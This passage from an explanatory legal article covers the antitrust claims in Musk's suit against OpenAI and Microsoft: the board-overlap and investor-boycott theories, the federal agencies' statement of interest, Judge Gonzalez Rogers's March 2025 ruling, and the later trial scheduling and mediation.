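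Templeton was the harder case because section 8 covers directors and officers, and she was only an observer at OpenAI. The lawyers argue that Microsoft itself was serving on the board through her. Hoffman was a full director of both companies, but section 8 does not apply if either company's competing sales are below $4,855,900. The board seats were at the charity, which had revenue of only $44,485 in 2022, so the lawyers would probably have had to count the for-profit entities' sales as the charity's.

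The two federal antitrust agencies, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, filed the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) on 10 January 2025, while the plaintiffs' request for a preliminary injunction was pending. They explained how they thought the judge should apply the law, but took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true or whether he should get the injunction.

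However, the agencies mostly supported the plaintiffs on the law. They argued that a director's resignation does not by itself end a section 8 case, because the violation might recur or the companies might still hold sensitive information they had exchanged. They also said that an observer can count as a director in some circumstances, and that a shared board seat may be unfair competition even if it falls outside section 8. They wrote that an unspoken agreement can be enough to establish a boycott, and that a victim's ability to find money elsewhere is no defence.

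Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* said the filing could make it harder for OpenAI to resist the injunction. Ferguson and Holyoak, two members of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote separately and cited the California Supreme Court's statement that federal cases "may assist" judges in deciding what is unfair under state law, wording that leaves state judges free to disagree with those cases.

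### The March 2025 ruling

Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers said she had "significant concerns" about the two people connected to Microsoft on OpenAI's board. A month later, she ruled against the plaintiffs on both the board seats and the investors. In the same order, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she refused to block OpenAI's conversion.

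OpenAI had argued that there was nothing to stop, because Hoffman and Templeton had already left. The plaintiffs relied on a 1953 Supreme Court case in which a director resigned just after the government sued, and the court held that the case could continue. Gonzalez Rogers found that case different because Templeton, the later of the two to leave, had resigned four months before Musk first sued over the board seats. A defendant can't end a valid lawsuit simply by stopping the conduct, but the plaintiff must have a present or threatened injury when the suit begins.

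The plaintiffs also cited a Ninth Circuit decision that had let a case proceed even though the director resigned before the complaint. The agencies had relied heavily on the same decision. Gonzalez Rogers held that following it here would conflict with later Supreme Court rulings. She found no evidence that Hoffman or Templeton was likely to return and dismissed Count XVI.

The judge did not discuss the agencies' point about information the companies might have kept. Her reasoning also fits an injunction, which prevents future harm, better than it fits the triple damages the plaintiffs wanted for past harm. Because she decided the count on timing, she never ruled on whether an observer qualifies as a director.

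The judge first removed Musk from the claim about investors, since any injury was xAI's. xAI's main evidence was three news articles, and she gave them little weight because they were hearsay, meaning second-hand accounts offered as proof. xAI later submitted statements from its own side, including from its chief financial officer, who said that one OpenAI investor had refused to invest in xAI because of the restriction. She disregarded the statements as too late and said they would not have changed the result. xAI admitted that it could not produce a sworn statement from any investor confirming its theory.

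Altman denied the allegation under oath. He said that OpenAI had told some investors they would lose access to its confidential information if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors, but could still invest in OpenAI. His account is self-interested, but it offers a legitimate reason for the restriction, since an investor closely involved with two rivals might pass secrets from one to the other. Even by his account, OpenAI gave some of its investors a reason not to invest in xAI.

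Gonzalez Rogers found no admissible evidence that Microsoft had agreed to a boycott, and wrote that being a major investor in OpenAI did not prove that it had. She also found no irreparable harm, because xAI had raised its $11 billion partly from OpenAI's own investors. That finding does not contradict the agencies' view of boycotts, because a company that can raise money elsewhere may still have a valid claim for damages, even though it has less need for an emergency order. She took no position on whose account was true, so xAI could try again with better evidence.

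### After the verdict

Gonzalez Rogers had offered an early trial on the trust claim only if the less central claims waited. She doubted that the full case could be ready before 2027 or 2028. On 4 April 2025 she scheduled the first trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025). The trial began in late April 2026.

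The finding that Musk sued too late over the charity does not settle these claims. The alleged pressure on investors came only weeks before the November complaint, although some exclusive deals are years older. Proving the claims is the bigger difficulty. On the day of the verdict, Swift (2026) observed in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that three weeks of testimony about intense competition in AI would not make a monopoly easier to prove.

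On 1 July 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and everything else in the case that had no final judgment (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). A mediator can't impose a result, so a second trial remained possible.

A group of ChatGPT users made a similar complaint about the computing deal, suing Microsoft for making OpenAI use only its cloud computing. Another federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim in September 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The decision does not bind Gonzalez Rogers, and xAI is suing as a competitor rather than a customer.

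Musk's companies also have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI. X Corp and SpaceXAI resolved their claims against Apple that same month but kept suing OpenAI (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*).
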